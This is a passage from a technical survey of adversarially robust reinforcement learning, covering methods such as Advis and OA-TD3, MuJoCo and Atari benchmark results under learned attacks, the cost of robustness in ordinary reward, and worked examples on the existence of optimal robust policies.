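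Importance sampling is the standard way to estimate the reward of policy π′ from episodes of policy π. It multiplies each episode's reward by a weight, the product of π′(a|s)/π(a|s) over the episode's steps. In the work-and-slip example, if an attack lowers the probabilities of work and recover from 0.9 to 0.8, each correct action multiplies the weight by about 0.89 and each mistake multiplies it by 2.

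The weights average 1, but their variance grows with episode length. In this example it is 1.9 after ten steps and about 38,000 after 100, so a few episodes would dominate the estimate. Andam and colleagues therefore use short windows from each episode and lower-variance estimators, and gradually increase the attack budget during training. Short windows make the estimate more stable but leave out the later consequences of an attack.

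Advis calculates the attacked probabilities from output bounds. An action that did better than average gets its lowest possible probability, and any other action gets its highest. This can differ from the worst case in two ways:

- The probabilities may not add up to 1. Suppose three actions have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first two are better than average, and an attacker can move 0.1. Advis would assign them 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3, which add up to 0.9. Andam and colleagues describe their estimators as unbiased or consistent, but this requires the probabilities to describe a real policy.
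- Like the one-step attacks, Advis judges actions by how well they work without an attack. In the fork with a base policy of 0.8 in each state and a budget of 0.2, it would make the same mistake and estimate a value of 3.2 instead of the true worst case, 2.0.

Andam and colleagues propose three training objectives. The first maximises the estimated reward under attack. The second minimises the squared difference between the rewards with and without an attack, and the third penalises the difference only when the attack lowers the reward. A policy that performs equally badly with and without an attack would minimise the last two, so they depend on the ordinary training objective to keep the reward high.

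Despite these approximations, Andam and colleagues report that Advis had better worst-case performance on MuJoCo robots than existing methods when they tested each agent against 2,328 learned attackers.

### Training for disturbed actions

Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, apply a similar idea to attacks on actions. The agent sees the true state and chooses a continuous action a, and the adversary changes it to a + δ, where no coordinate of δ exceeds ε in size. Their critic learns the action value under attack:

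Q_adv(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[ min_δ E[ Q_adv(s′, a′ + δ) ] ]

The outer average is over the next state s′, and the inner average is over the agent's next action a′. The adversary chooses δ without seeing which action the agent draws.

Nie and colleagues' method, optimal adversary-aware policy iteration, repeatedly calculates the current policy's value against the worst adversary, then finds the policy with the highest worst-case value in each state according to this calculation. They prove that no state's worst-case value falls from one round to the next and that the method converges to an optimal policy.

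The theorem covers policies that choose actions at random, but one of the practical versions, OA-TD3, trains only deterministic policies. This can rule out the best defence. In the earlier example where the reward is the executed action's distance from 0, an adversary who can shift the action by 0.2 limits a deterministic agent's reward to 0.8, while an agent that chooses −1 or 1 with equal probability still averages 1.

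OA-TD3 also combines two gradients, one that improves ordinary reward and one that improves reward under attack. When they conflict, it removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. For example, if the gradients are (1, 0) and (−1, 1), they become (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). A small step along their average, (0.25, 0.75), improves both objectives, whereas a small step along the average of the original gradients, (0, 0.5), improves only reward under attack.

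The table compares OA-TD3 with TD3, the standard algorithm it extends. The strongest attack in this test used a critic of the same type as Q_adv, trained separately for each agent, to choose disturbances.

| Robot | TD3, no attack | TD3, strongest attack | OA-TD3, no attack | OA-TD3, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,548 | 719 | 6,228 | 2,853 |
| Walker | 3,953 | 740 | 4,725 | 1,172 |
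| Hopper | 3,155 | 621 | 3,618 | 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 | 2,941 | 12,088 | 3,228 |

OA-TD3 improved every figure, but on three of the four robots the attack still removed about three quarters of the reward. An attacker trained on whole episodes might remove more. Another method is to train alongside an attacker, as Tessler and colleagues do for their two action models. The better of its two versions earned a reward of only 705 in Ant without an attack.

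### How much reward survived the strongest attacks?

Sun and colleagues showed how much the choice of attack affects these comparisons. In Ant, the SA-PPO agent scored 2,511 under SA-RL but −1,296 under PA-AD, while the PA-ATLA agent still scored 2,986 under PA-AD. In Hopper, the PA-ATLA agent scored 1,529 under SA-RL and 2,521 under PA-AD, so the attack it was trained against was not the most damaging one in the test.

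*Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* tested more methods with the same budgets. For each agent, the table gives the average reward without an attack and then the lowest average under any attack in the paper. RADIAL-PPO is the continuous-action version of Oikarinen and colleagues' method.

| Training method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 7,117 / −660 | 3,167 / 160 | 4,472 / 804 | 5,687 / −2,580 |
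| SA-PPO | 3,632 / 2,512 | 3,705 / 856 | 4,487 / 1,042 | 4,292 / −1,296 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 4,724 / 2,674 | 3,740 / 1,439 | 5,251 / 1,395 | 5,076 / 1,544 |
| ATLA | 6,157 / 2,576 | 3,291 / 1,232 | 3,842 / 1,224 | 5,359 / 220 |
| PA-ATLA | 6,289 / 3,840 | 3,449 / 1,529 | 4,178 / 2,248 | 5,469 / 2,986 |
| WocaR-RL | 6,032 / 4,269 | 3,616 / 2,390 | 4,156 / 2,722 | 5,596 / 3,164 |

The HalfCheetah results show the difference between the two aims of robust training, reducing the loss from attacks and raising the reward under the worst attack. Attacks reduced the SA-PPO agent's reward by 1,120 and the WocaR-RL agent's by 1,763. But the WocaR-RL agent still earned more under its worst attack than the SA-PPO agent did without any attack.

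These figures are from 2022 and are upper bounds on the worst-case rewards. The paper used 100 attackers of each learned type and reported the worst result. In later tests by Andam and colleagues, Robust SARSA reduced the reward of a Walker agent trained against PA-AD to 1,624. In the 2022 test, the same type of attack left the PA-ATLA agent with 3,966. The two tests used different agents and code, but the older results may well overstate robustness.

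On Atari, the gains depended heavily on the game. With a limit of 3/255 per pixel, the WocaR-RL agent for Pong still averaged 19.7 out of 21 under PA-AD. The WocaR-RL agent for RoadRunner scored 44,156 without an attack and 8,239 under PA-AD, while the RADIAL agent scored 1,290 under PA-AD. Under a gradient attack, the two RoadRunner agents had scored almost the same, with 38,720 for WocaR-RL and 38,576 for RADIAL.

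### The price in ordinary reward

Robust agents sometimes earn more reward without an attack than ordinarily trained agents do. On Humanoid, a simulated robot with 376 numbers in its observation, SA-PPO raised the unattacked reward from 5,271 to as much as 6,624, and OA-TD3 did better than TD3 on all four robots. This couldn't happen if ordinary training had found the best possible policy. The extra objective evidently helped these agents find policies that also do better without an attack, so the results don't show that making a policy robust never lowers its unattacked reward.

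On HalfCheetah, WocaR-RL reduced the ordinary reward by 15% and SA-PPO reduced it by 49%. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* varied the weight on the worst-attack value for three robots and found that more weight improved results under attack but lowered ordinary reward.

The environment and the attacker's budget determine whether some loss is unavoidable. Suppose the attacker can move an observation by at most ε, and any two observations that need different actions are more than 2ε apart. Then no false observation can come from two states that need different actions, so a suitable network can act perfectly under every attack. If the observations are closer together, the attacker can make two such states look identical, and the agent must respond the same way in both even though they need different actions.

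The fork shows what a compromise can look like. With a total variation budget of 0.3, the agent's probability of advancing determines both its ordinary and its worst-case value:

| Probability of advancing | Ordinary value | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4.7 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 0.7 | 8.5 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 4.0 |

Always advancing is better here than advancing with probability 0.7, because it has the same worst case and a higher ordinary value. A training method that maximises a weighted average of the two values would always advance if the worst-case value had less than about 88% of the weight, and always stop if it had more. A developer can get a policy in between by setting a minimum for the worst-case value instead. If that minimum is 4.5, the best choice is to advance with probability 0.2.

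### Is there always a best robust policy?

Tessler and colleagues proved that when an adversary takes control with probability ρ, one deterministic policy has the highest worst-case value from every starting state. The agent sees the true state, so it can choose the best response in each state separately. Nie and colleagues proved a similar result for bounded disturbances, although the best policy may have to randomize its actions.

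An observation attack can make the agent respond to one state as if it were another, so its choices in different states are linked. This is why no policy is best from every state in Zhang and colleagues' three-state example. The agent can "stay" where it is or "move" to the next state in a cycle. Moving earns 1 in the first state, staying earns 1 in the other two, and every other choice earns nothing. The attacker can make any state look like any other, and the discount factor γ is 0.99.

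| Policy | Worst case from state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Stay with probability 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Any other deterministic policy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To earn 100 from states 2 and 3, the agent must always stay there. If it ever moves when it sees state 1, the attacker can show it state 1 in the other states and lower their values. So it must always stay in state 1 too, where staying earns nothing. No policy can keep both values at 100 and also have a positive value in state 1.

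A developer can avoid this problem by specifying where episodes start. With finitely many states and actions, some policy then has the highest worst-case value, because that value changes continuously with the policy. If episodes are equally likely to start in any of the three states, for instance, always staying averages 66.7, more than the other policies in the table. McMahan and colleagues' hardness result still applies, so finding the best policy may take too long.

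Zhang and colleagues prove their result only for policies without memory, and they suggest studying policies that use the past. In this example, memory almost removes the conflict if the agent can also see its true rewards. The agent can ignore its observations and stay once. If it earns 1, it is in state 2 or 3 and should keep staying. If it earns nothing, it is in state 1, so it should move once and then stay forever. This policy has worst-case values of 99, 100 and 100. Moving first can earn the full 100 from state 1, but it earns nothing on that step from state 2 or 3.
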